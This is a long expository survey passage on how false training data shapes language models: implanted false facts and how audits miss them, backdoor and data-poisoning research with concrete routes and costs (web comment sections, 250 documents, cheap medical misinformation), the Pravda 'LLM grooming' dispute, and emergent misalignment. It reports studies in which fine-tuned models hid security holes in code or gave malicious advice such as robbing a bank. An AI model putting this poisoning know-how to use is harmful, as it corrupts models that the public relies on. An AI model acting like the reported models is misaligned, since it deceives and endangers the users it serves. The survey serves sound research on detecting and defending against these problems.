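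When 10 percent of the passages were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 percent of the time. That rate rose to 27 to 33 percent when half the passages were false, and to over 55 percent when at least 90 percent were. Answers that matched neither version stayed at roughly 25 to 35 percent throughout, so the additional false answers mostly replaced correct ones. When half the passages were false, correct answers therefore made up between 32 and 48 percent of the total, which suggests that the models' original pretraining gave the correct answer a modest advantage at best.

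The models usually kept preferring the right answer through a long stretch of training, then switched within a short one. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the reversal appeared mainly in the later layers. Churina and colleagues restored the right preference in up to 56.8 percent of cases by replacing the activations at one point with those of the untouched model. The false answers also carried over poorly from English to Russian. When asked in Russian about facts that had been falsified in English, the models more often gave answers that matched neither the true version nor the false one.

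Churina and colleagues found that models' answers shifted most on concrete, widely known facts. This may be compatible with the finding that bold claims are hard to implant, though the two seem to conflict. Their study measured which of two answers a model prefers, which is closer to repeating a claim than to reasoning with it. Many of the false claims they used also conflict with little else the model has learned. For example, a model can name the tiger as the fastest animal without any change to what it has learned about physics.

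Training on the false passages sharply lowered scores on HellaSwag, the test of everyday scenes, while training on true passages lowered them only modestly. TruthfulQA scores mostly stayed the same because that test asks about other falsehoods. The 7-billion-parameter models improved on a logic test, for no known reason. The corpus covered only 52 facts, which makes it very unlike a normal update. After long training, the models' explanations of their false answers broke down into repetition, which suggests that the narrowness of the corpus itself did some harm.

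### A game about capital cities

Developers usually check a model for a false belief by asking about it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested whether a model's answer to a direct question predicts the decisions that depend on that answer. They trained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and matching models on the same corpus with the true capitals. In the main experiment, each capital appeared in 1,000 statements. They then had all the models play a guessing game that was not in their training data.

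The game has eight city cards, including the true capital and the false one, and each card has a seven-digit binary code. The model never sees the board. It answers seven questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?", one for each digit of the code. The first question lists the four cities whose codes have a 1 as the first digit, the second lists those with a 1 as the second digit, and so on. A fixed rule then picks the card whose code is closest to the model's seven answers, so only those answers can change the choice.

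Any two codes differ in exactly four places, so the rule can correct any single wrong answer. Berlin can beat Paris only if at least three of the four answers that distinguish them favour Berlin, or two if a tie-break favours it. The table gives percentages, and the arrows run from the models trained on true capitals to those trained on false ones.

| Model | False answer to direct question | False capital chosen in game | True capital chosen in game |
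|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 → 21.3 | 56.5 → 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100.0 | 1.6 → 5.6 | 88.7 → 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 97.2 | 1.8 → 4.9 | 91.4 → 87.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.4 | 2.4 → 6.8 | 84.7 → 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4 | 1.1 → 2.8 | 95.8 → 88.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6 | 3.1 → 13.4 | 88.1 → 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6 | 0.3 → 2.7 | 99.4 → 96.1 |
| Kimi Linear 48B | 95.8 | 2.6 → 6.4 | 84.2 → 78.9 |

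When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital 95.8 to 100 percent of the time, but in the game, choices of the false capital rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Some of the smaller increases are no larger than the variation between training runs. The false training did more harm than these increases show, because a mixture of true and false answers can make the rule produce a third city. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, and choices of the false capital account for only 10.3 of those points.

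The correcting rule doesn't explain the gap, because the training already had a much weaker effect on single questions that separated the two capitals than on the direct questions. On these single questions, the smallest Qwen model favoured the false side 42.4 percent of the time after false training, compared with 27 to 29 percent after true training. A likely reason for the weaker effect is that the direct questions were openings for the model to complete, much like the training statements, while asking whether the capital is among four cities requires the model to use the same fact in an unfamiliar way.

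That would also explain why implanted claims affected so many tasks in the experiments of Slocum and colleagues, which used far more varied documents. But varied documents don't always make a model act on a claim it can recall. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (2026), by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, reports that models often recalled an implanted claim when asked about it, without it affecting their reasoning or actions in later tasks. Apollo's researchers see this as a problem of salience, meaning that nothing in the task brought the claim up. They got better results with documents closer to the task. For example, a general document about European regulators preferring cautious programming might not affect a coding task, but a document about how to write that particular kind of code for those regulators might.

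A model can also act on a false claim while still preferring the true answer when asked directly. After training on 500 false statements per capital instead of 1,000, each of the two smallest Qwen models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. A developer who asked directly would have passed these facts. In the smaller model, however, the same facts accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the false training changed a correct choice into the false capital. In the larger model, they accounted for 12 of 18. The smaller model's average odds in favour of the true capital on these facts, measured per token, had fallen from about 100 million to 1 to about 1.2 to 1. A test that records only which answer the model prefers would miss this drop.

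### When correction repairs only the answer

Tian and Rizoiu also tried to repair the damage by training poisoned models on the true capitals. In one experiment, the corrected models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4 percent of direct comparisons. In the game, they chose it only 10.8 percent of the time, slightly worse than picking one of the eight cards at random. Models that had never seen the false statements but received the same correction chose it 88.4 percent of the time.

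The corrected models seem to have lost the ability to answer this kind of question, which is serious damage, but they don't seem to have kept a hidden belief in Berlin. They chose the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards. They answered "true" about half the time whether or not the right answer was true, and did badly even on questions where both capitals were on the same side.

The result may also be unusual, since it comes from three runs of one model in which false statements had replaced the true ones. When the false statements had appeared alongside true ones, the corrected models still chose the right card 82.7 percent of the time. In the Llama and Gemma experiments, the corrective training harmed even models that hadn't been trained on false statements, so those experiments can't show whether the earlier falsehoods added to the harm.

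### The bushfire posts

Real misinformation usually comes as a story with several parts. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested 183 arsonists in New South Wales. Police said that 183 people had faced legal action of some kind and that 24 of them had been charged with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen3.5 model on the posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text. The posts made up 1.76 percent of the training tokens. The researchers then asked the model for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

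After false training, 15 of 36 answers included the assertion that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training and 3 of 36 after corrected training. Of the 15 assertions, 13 were in answers to the ten prompts, out of twelve, that did not mention arson. The three false-training runs produced 2, 5 and 8 assertions in 12 answers each, and even the lowest of these counts was higher than the count from any neutral or corrected run.

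Only 7 of the 15 answers gave the number 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133. To find out which part of the posts taught the claim, Tian and Rizoiu wrote new passages that paired each number (24 or 183) with each description (charges or arrests). Passages about arrests led models to assert arrests in 58 percent of answers with the number 24 and in 67 percent with 183. Passages about charges never did so, even when they gave the inflated number. With only 12 answers per combination, the percentages are uncertain, but the contrast between the two descriptions is clear. Mistaking charges for arrests is a smaller error than inflating the number, because some of the people charged had presumably been arrested. An answer that mentions 24 arrests is therefore much closer to the truth than one that mentions 183.

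As training continued, replies that gave exactly the false number, 183, fell from 22 of 48 at an early checkpoint to 3 of 48 at a late one. Tian and Rizoiu also checked whether the number in each reply exceeded 50 or 100, as someone might when deciding how seriously to take arson. The answers to these checks were wrong in 78 of 96 cases at the early checkpoint and 86 of 96 at the late one, because the models by then gave other numbers that were also too high. The false posts explain only part of this error, since models trained on neutral text were wrong in 68 of 96 cases at the late checkpoint. Models trained on corrected posts were wrong in 48 of 96, and no model in any group gave the true number at the end.

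### Whether the models believe the claims

Some of this behaviour looks very much like belief. A fine-tuned model applies the claim without being reminded and defends it in an argument. Slocum and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with an ordinary model told to pretend that a claim was true. The ordinary model did well on direct questions but did worse when also told to scrutinize its reasoning, while the fine-tuned models mostly held on to their claims under the same instruction.

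Sutradhar and Roger looked for private disbelief in a model's activations. They used the Jacobian lens, which translates activity in the middle layers into words the model might be about to produce, to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" came up. These words were prominent when the original model processed a false claim, but not when a fine-tuned model processed the claim it had been trained on. This is evidence that the fine-tuned model wasn't secretly rejecting the claim, although it could have represented doubt in a way the lens doesn't detect.

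The main argument against calling it belief is that the models are inconsistent. The same Haiku model calculated with the cube law but rejected it on reflection. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues implanted the claim that human reviewers skip any code marked with an "ignore" comment, and instructed the model to hide security holes in code. The model sometimes added such comments, even though it almost always judged the claim false when it compared the two versions. This second example is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it looks, because a person planning something dishonest might also act on a rumour they doubted if doing so had no downside.

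Inconsistency alone can't settle whether a model believes a claim, because people are inconsistent too. Psychologists have found that people often go on reasoning from a story after accepting that it was false. A bigger problem is that researchers define "belief" differently. Churina and colleagues define it as a preference between two competing answers, and by that definition nearly every model in the capital game believed its false capitals. Most of the models did not believe them by Wang and colleagues' definition, which requires consistent behaviour across many contexts. "Belief" seems a fair description for the plausible claims in *Believe It or Not*, which passed nearly every test. For the cube law, it is more informative to say where the model uses the claim and where it rejects it.

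### What direct questions can miss

A wrong answer to a direct question shows that a model will repeat a falsehood, which matters if users will ask the same question, but it is a poor guide to everything else the model does. An auditor who wants to know whether a model can safely write briefings has to read its briefings, and preferably compare them with those of a model trained the same way on accurate text. Without that comparison, an auditor might have blamed the Facebook posts for all 86 wrong decisions about arson. A search for the number 183 would have missed more than half of the briefings that asserted arson arrests.

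When the model still gives the right answer, the auditor can check how strongly it prefers that answer, as in the capital game. This requires the model's probabilities, which people outside the company that built it often can't see. The test also has to be kept out of training. Sutradhar and Roger rewarded one model for acting on false claims without mentioning that the claims came from its prompt, and its belief scores rose. They warn that such scores are harder to trust, because the model may have learned only to pass the test.

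All these checks require the auditor to know which falsehood to look for. Slocum and colleagues found that asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often led it to name the implanted one. They attribute this to the synthetic documents, which repeatedly described the false claim as surprising. Most falsehoods in an ordinary corpus come from people who thought they were common knowledge, so there is little reason to expect the question to reveal them.

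## Deliberately poisoned training data

Someone who plants a falsehood on purpose can make it much harder to find than an ordinary mistake. Researchers usually study this with backdoors, which are behaviours that a model shows only when its prompt contains a certain trigger, such as a phrase nobody would type by accident. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger will see a normal model. The theory of malicious errors allows for this, since its adversary decides where a learner fails while the learner's average accuracy stays high.

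### 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through each corpus. The documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the model's output. A rise of 50 already meant visibly broken text. With 250 documents the rise was over 200 in models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed.

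The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 percent of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. In earlier experiments, researchers had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1 percent. At that rate the attacker would need about 7,000 documents of this length for the smallest model and about 155,000 for the largest, so larger corpora would be harder to poison. If the number needed stays constant, larger corpora are easier to poison, because they draw on more places where someone could put the same 250 documents. It is still unknown whether the number stays constant for models much larger than 13 billion parameters.

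Clean text doesn't dilute the poison, probably because none of it contains the trigger. The largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, and nothing in them taught it a different response to that phrase. A false claim about the capital of France, by contrast, has to compete with many true ones. So 250 is not the number of documents needed to make a model believe a falsehood, although news reports often present it that way. For example, Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, a Czech article on Russian propaganda, states that 250 documents are enough to get information into a model of any size.

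Fine-tuning follows the same pattern. Souly and colleagues needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to give GPT-3.5 Turbo a backdoor that made it answer in German with a success rate of 80 percent, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. *PoisonForge* (2026) used a type of task as the trigger instead of a phrase. Ten poisoned examples, 1 percent of the fine-tuning set, produced the planted behaviour in 38.8 percent of cases on average across 12 models. On other tasks, the behaviour appeared in 0.47 percent of cases, and scores on three standard benchmarks changed by less than a percentage point.

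### What later training removes

Post-training may remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues tested this with a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German after the trigger. They treated German output as a stand-in for harmful output and fine-tuned the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. In a 6.9-billion-parameter model, 2,000 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to almost zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples cut it to below 30 percent. More pretraining on clean text also weakened the backdoor, but slowly.

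This test favoured the developer, because the corrective examples targeted the behaviour that the attacker had planted. A real developer wouldn't need to know the trigger but would have to guess the behaviour. Safety training covers requests for dangerous help, so it might well weaken a backdoor that unlocks such help. It is less likely to weaken one that makes a model misstate a particular drug's side effects.

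Model size may also matter. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Evan Hubinger and others in which backdoors were more likely to survive safety training in larger models, though those backdoors came from fine-tuning, not pretraining. They call the evidence inconclusive and say they have not demonstrated an attack that survives realistic post-training.

### How damage grows with the share of poison

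Poison can also make a model worse in general, without any trigger. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with different shares ε of corrupted tokens and measured Δ, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. They found roughly

Δ ≈ C · ε^a,

where C and a depend on the model's size and on how long it trains.

Halder and colleagues measured values of a that were not whole numbers, although a simple argument predicts that a is 2. A fully trained model is at a minimum of its loss, where small parameter changes in any direction do little damage. If the poison shifts the parameters by a distance proportional to ε, the damage should grow as ε², so halving the poison should cut the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues proved that this holds whenever the damage varies smoothly with ε, so their measurements imply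 that it does not always do so.

They attribute this to how much of what a model learns comes from rare examples. They worked out the effect exactly for a simplified learning problem with many separate features, where a number q describes how rare the informative examples are. The damage grows as ε^(q/(q+2)) if each feature has only a few clean examples, and as ε^(2−2/q) if each has plenty. For q = 2 the exponents are 1/2 and 1, so removing 99 percent of the poison would reduce the damage to a tenth in the first case and to a hundredth in the second, whereas the smooth calculation predicts a ten-thousandth.

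When there are few clean examples, one poisoned example can dominate the feature it hits, and removing poison only reduces the number of features hit. The poison is diluted in every feature when there are many clean examples. This fits the suspicion that rare subjects, like the medieval monk with two or three biographers, are the most exposed. But the proof covers only the simplified problem, and applying it to language models depends on assumptions that Halder and colleagues leave open. It also doesn't predict whether a backdoor works, since a model can have a working backdoor and still predict clean text as well as before.

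### From a web page to the corpus

In all these experiments the researchers put the poison straight into the training data. An outsider would have to get it there through the web, past the software that collects and filters text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for one route, the comment sections of ordinary websites:

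0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percent.

The first factor is the share of pages with comments. Comments were detected on 3.4 percent of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive that supplies most of the text in many corpora. The second is the chance that an inserted comment remains after software has reduced the page to plain text. The third is the chance that the page then passes the filters. Rules about features such as length and repetition kept 28.8 percent of the pages, a language filter kept 40.4 percent of those, and a quality filter kept 47.1 percent of what remained, so 5.5 percent passed all three. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2 percent of the time, so the planted text had little effect on filtering. The filters evaluate each page as a whole, so the article above a comment helps the comment pass.

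Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 percent is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in one large open corpus. The comparison overstates what an attacker is likely to achieve, because reaching that figure would mean trying every page in the archive. Placing 250 documents, however, would take attempts on about 190,000 randomly chosen pages, which automated commenting could manage. The real number could be higher, because the researchers inserted their comments into saved copies of pages, not live sites, where spam protection and moderators would stop some comments. They also tested only one set of filters.

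Other routes and other kinds of poison were less effective. Text in automated advertisements never reached the corpus because crawlers don't save it. Having a model rewrite web pages before training, as some developers do, removed gibberish attacks but left about two thirds of the planted false claims.

Graf and colleagues tested the effect of such claims by training models on short passages that favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often the model gave the higher probability to a new statement favouring the same company. The table shows the increase over an unpoisoned model, in percentage points, before and after instruction training, which is fine-tuning on example conversations. These conversations contained no poison.

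| Parameters | 0.001% poison, before | 0.001% poison, after | 0.1% poison, before | 0.1% poison, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 3.1 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

At the higher dose, 40 percent of the effect remained after instruction training in the smallest model, 28 and 25 percent in the next two, and 4 and 14 percent in the two largest. At the lower dose, about 60 to 65 percent remained in the three smallest models, and 14 and 21 percent in the two largest. Each pair of companies had only 20 test items, so differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance.

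The lower dose had more effect on larger models before instruction training. This agrees with the finding that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share, because the corpora grew with the models, so the largest model was trained on 20 times as many poisoned passages as the smallest. No trigger isolated these claims from the rest of the corpus, but they also had little competition. The unpoisoned models showed almost no preference between the companies, and shifting a near-even preference is easier than overturning a well-known fact.

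The decline with size is reassuring, but the largest model tested is tiny by current standards, and Hubinger's result showed the opposite trend. One possible reason for the difference is that a preference without a trigger affects ordinary output, which later training can change, while a backdoor stays dormant during that training.

### Medical misinformation

Medicine is a harder target because a corpus contains much accurate text about it. Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack on the Pile, a widely used open corpus. According to TechSpot, they chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medication, to which the Pile contained more than 14 million references. They had GPT-3.5 write convincing misinformation, replaced a small part of the real material with it and trained models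 on the result. Those models gave more false answers on the targeted topics and more harmful answers on untargeted medical subjects.

The team then lowered the share of misinformation to 0.001 percent of the training data, and over 7 percent of the model's answers still contained false information. That figure is hard to judge without the error rate of an unpoisoned model, but NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, describes the increase in the risk of medical harm as significant. The poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on five medical benchmarks. Instruction training and more careful prompts did not undo the damage, a worse result than Graf and colleagues had in their larger models.

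Alber and colleagues calculated that poisoning the same share of a corpus of 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles and cost less than 100 dollars. This assumes that the effect depends on the share of poisoned articles. If it depends on their number, as it does for backdoors, far fewer might be enough. But the share may matter here, because the corpus also contains true medical claims that contradict the false ones, whereas nothing in it contradicts a meaningless trigger. Settling this would require training models on corpora of several sizes that contain the same falsehoods. The physician Carew also names the use of a single corpus as a significant limitation.

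As a defence, the team proposed checking a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical terms, such as which drug treats which disease. A program picks out the medical terms in an answer and looks up whether the graph supports the stated connection. In a simulation, the check caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content. Its great advantage over all the audits in the previous section is that nobody has to know in advance which falsehood to look for.

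The check would also be less useful if it raised many false alarms. If one answer in 1,000 were harmful and the check wrongly flagged 5 percent of the others, it would raise more than 50 false alarms for every harmful answer it caught. The graph also has to be correct, and the medical literature that such graphs draw on includes treatments that doctors have since abandoned.

### The Pravda network

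The best-known suspected attempt to poison commercial models is the Pravda network, which is unrelated to the newspaper Pravda. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes about 150 websites that only republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, estimated that they published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read them, and The Decoder reports that one of the sites gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, therefore suggested in February 2025 that the network is aimed at the programs that collect text for chatbots, a practice it called LLM grooming.

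There is some evidence that Russian propagandists intend to influence AI. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told a conference there that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* summarizes a Bloomberg report on another Russian organisation's leaked plans to build reference websites for inclusion in AI datasets. But plans show only what their writers hoped to achieve, or what they wanted their funders to believe.

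NewsGuard was the first to measure an effect. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false story in 33.55 percent of responses, debunked it in 48.22 percent and gave no answer in 18.22 percent, according to the full figures in Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives Surreptitiously*.

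A reply in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less repetition of false claims. Its researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions in April 2025, repeated them from two countries and collected 416 answers. Only 5 percent supported a false claim, and 8 percent cited a Pravda site, usually with some warning. The researchers accuse NewsGuard of withholding its full list of questions, wording some of them to get around safety filters, and counting answers that mentioned a claim in order to dispute it. Their own sample is small, because the 416 answers cover only 13 questions.

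They attribute the remaining cases to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Nearly all the citations of Pravda sites came in answers to very specific questions that matched Pravda stories. They argue that if grooming worked, the citations should have appeared across all kinds of questions. This doesn't follow, because planted text should also have the most influence where nothing competes with it, and a network that invents events creates subjects that no reliable source covers. Their results do show that people who ask ordinary questions about the war will rarely see Pravda material.

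### Training or live search

A chatbot that cites a Pravda page has usually found it by searching the web while answering. The model may never have seen the page in training, so the citation is not evidence of poisoned training data. NewsGuard's summary refers to the "retrieved data" of chatbots.

The evidence that Pravda content reaches models through training is weaker. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports finding Pravda content in Common Crawl, along with other signs that language models were trained on it. But a page's presence in Common Crawl doesn't show that a model was trained on it, since filters remove most pages before training. The network also copies other outlets, so a model that reproduces one of its stories could have learned it from the original.

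Research on Chinese state media offers better evidence that propaganda can affect models through training. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined corpus searches, training experiments and audits of commercial models. According to the project's page *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, such text makes up 1.64 percent of the Chinese part of one open corpus, about 41 times the share that comes from Chinese Wikipedia. Good Authority reports that commercial models could reproduce passages of it, and that adding more of it to a model's training data changed the model's output. The audits date from 2023 and 2024, but Messing, one of the researchers, has since found that newer models complete state-media phrases substantially more often than older ones did.

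The Chinese government produced this text to influence people, not language models, so it isn't poisoning in the strict sense. The government had also removed many of the competing accounts. A propaganda network that has to compete with a free press in English is in a much weaker position.

### Chatbots and propaganda in 2026

Most of the recent evidence concerns live search. The Global Disinformation Index tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly cover. Its report, *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026), says that Claude repeated the claim in 70 percent of 128 answers and Mistral in 71 percent.

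These figures include answers that repeat a claim and then question it. Asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral gave four kinds of answer in eight attempts, from finding no evidence to stating the capture as fact. Claude presented the claim as true in 28 percent of the answers that repeated one, and Mistral did so in 48 percent. Those answers made up about a fifth of all Claude's answers and a third of Mistral's, on questions chosen to be difficult.

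Other tests found lower rates. The think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a different Russian group, which the European Union has sanctioned. About one answer in six supported the claims, 31 percent used them without naming their source, and 52 percent refuted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). The German broadcaster NDR found chatbots citing the Pravda network in only 2 of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz. The results vary mostly with the questions, so no single percentage describes how often chatbots spread Russian propaganda.

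Blocking known propaganda sites helps less than one might expect. GDI had Claude search with and without a list of 191 excluded sites. The sites appeared in 30 of 34 searches without the list and in 1 with it, but the answers agreed with the false claims about as often either way (10 and 13 times). The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) gives a likely reason. Trained readers judged 2,183 search results in nine languages, and a list of propaganda sites missed most of the documents that supported Russian narratives, because mainstream sites also carried those narratives. Developers who exclude such sites from a training corpus face the same problem. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for example, describes a European model whose developers excluded the Pravda network.

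### Harm in deployed models

None of this work documents a commercial model that an outsider has backdoored through its pretraining corpus. Such a backdoor could still exist undetected, because companies rarely disclose their corpora and a backdoor is designed to stay hidden until someone uses the trigger. The laboratory attacks show that a small number of documents can change a model, but not whether an outsider could get such documents into a current company's corpus and have the effect survive everything the company does to the model afterwards.

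False answers through live search, by contrast, have reached the public. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that people in the European Union receive at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine every month. The estimate multiplies survey figures on the use of chatbots for news by the popularity of Ukraine as a search topic, the number of answers per visit and the share of answers with Russian influence. An error in any of these figures produces a proportional error in the total, and estimates of the last one can differ more than sixfold, as the NewsGuard dispute showed. Nobody knows how many of the people who received these answers came to believe something false.

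## How training on falsehoods can change a model's conduct

Training a model on a few thousand wrong answers about one subject can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In this research, an answer is misaligned if it shows an intent to harm or control people or encourages something illegal or unethical. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice, then asking it for ten ways to get money quickly. The fine-tuned model suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money, whereas the original model had suggested freelance work and selling valuables.

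### From insecure code to bad advice

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by accident in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security hole that the user hadn't asked for and the answer didn't mention. When asked about other things, the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two comparison models that passed the same tests. One learned from secure answers to the same requests. The other learned from the insecure answers, but with the requests changed to ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. In these tests, then, training on the insecure code caused misconduct only when writing that code meant deceiving the user.

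How often the model misbehaved depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time on eight questions that Betley's team had picked for their interesting results, and 6 percent of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, extended the experiment to ordinary advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and mathematics, with correct and incorrect answers to each. Fine-tuning on the incorrect answers in any one subject made the model broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on the correct ones did not. Edward Turner and colleagues got similar results with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about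 extreme sports. Some of their models, with only 14 billion parameters, gave misaligned answers 40 percent of the time and were coherent 99 percent of the time.

### Why the damage spreads

The leading explanation is that the training changes which character the model plays. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), pretraining teaches a model to imitate the many real and fictional people whose words appear in the corpus. Post-training then selects and refines one character, a helpful assistant. Each further training example acts as evidence about what this assistant is like. Malicious or sarcastic people are more likely than honest ones to give wrong medical answers, so training on such answers makes the assistant more malicious or sarcastic in general.

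Bayes' rule shows how quickly such evidence could add up. Suppose a model starts with odds of 10,000 to 1 that the assistant is honest rather than a deceiver. Suppose also that an honest assistant gets one medical question in 100 wrong, while a deceiver gets half of them wrong. Each wrong answer then multiplies the odds that the assistant is a deceiver by 50. After three wrong answers, those odds are 12.5 to 1 in favour.

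But a third character, who is honest about everything except medicine, would explain the same answers equally well, since the examples are all about medicine. As with the forged corpus about Wichita, the outcome depends on which hypothesis the learner initially favours. Anna Soligo and colleagues argue that models favour the general bad character because it is easier to learn. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarizes their finding that the broad solution is more stable than the narrow one and fits the training examples with a lower penalty. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning-rate schedule while training on risky financial advice, to look for a narrow solution. They found no version that fitted the examples as well and behaved much better.

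Evidence for the bad character also appears inside the models. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning and found a pattern that had become much stronger. In ordinary text, this pattern is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed such answers. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four open models. They searched a million web documents for text that activates these patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fiction may therefore be where models learn the bad characters that training on false answers later brings out.

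### Harmless answers that the model disbelieves

Few developers would knowingly train a model on dangerous medical advice, but *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, November 2026) reported that harmless falsehoods can change a model's conduct in the same way. The falsehoods concerned school mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports.

The researchers first instructed a model to answer the questions wrongly, then had it rewrite each answer three times, making it more wrong each time. A second model rated how wrong every answer was on a scale of 1 to 10, and the researchers sorted the answers into five groups by rating. When the question was where to see the Eiffel Tower, a mildly wrong answer was Madrid, and one of the worst was that the tower is floating in the Gulf of Mexico. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each group separately and asked it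 unrelated questions, including Betley's.

In mathematics, misaligned answers rose from 4 percent after training on the mildest errors to over 60 percent after training on the worst. The other subjects showed the same trend. General ability hardly changed. The model scored slightly lower on a broad knowledge test after some of the trivia training and on an instruction-following test after some of the cooking training, but these losses did not grow as the errors got worse. A developer who checked only these scores would have seen almost no sign of a problem, even in a model that gave misaligned answers most of the time.

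The fine-tuned models also seemed to retain the correct answers. They gave wrong answers to open questions, like those in their training data, but when offered a list of options, they still gave the true one the highest probability. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that this inconsistency causes the misalignment, because a model that learns to assert what it represents as false is learning to be dishonest.

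This first experiment can't establish that, because the answers the model disbelieved most were also the most absurd. An assistant that says the Eiffel Tower is in the sea seems to be joking or sabotaging the task, whatever the model believes. The result also conflicts with an earlier finding by Wang and colleagues that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Their scoring may explain part of the difference, since they counted absurd or satirical answers as incoherent, and models trained on obvious errors gave more of them. Subtly wrong medical advice is also more dangerous than absurd medical advice because a patient might follow it, whereas a subtly wrong answer about the offside rule is harmless.

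### One false fact at a time

The second experiment in *Knowingly Wrong* comes closer to separating disbelief from absurdity. It used 12 single facts that the model already held firmly, such as the result of Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the EU. For each fact, the researchers had a model answer 120 questions as if the opposite were true, for example as if Remain had won by 52 percent to 48. They generated the false answers in two ways. In one, they instructed the model to answer incorrectly, based on the false claim, and never to admit that it was false. In the other, they described a world in which Remain had won, and the consequences, and told the model that this was true. They then deleted the instructions and descriptions, so the fine-tuning data contained only ordinary questions and confident false answers.

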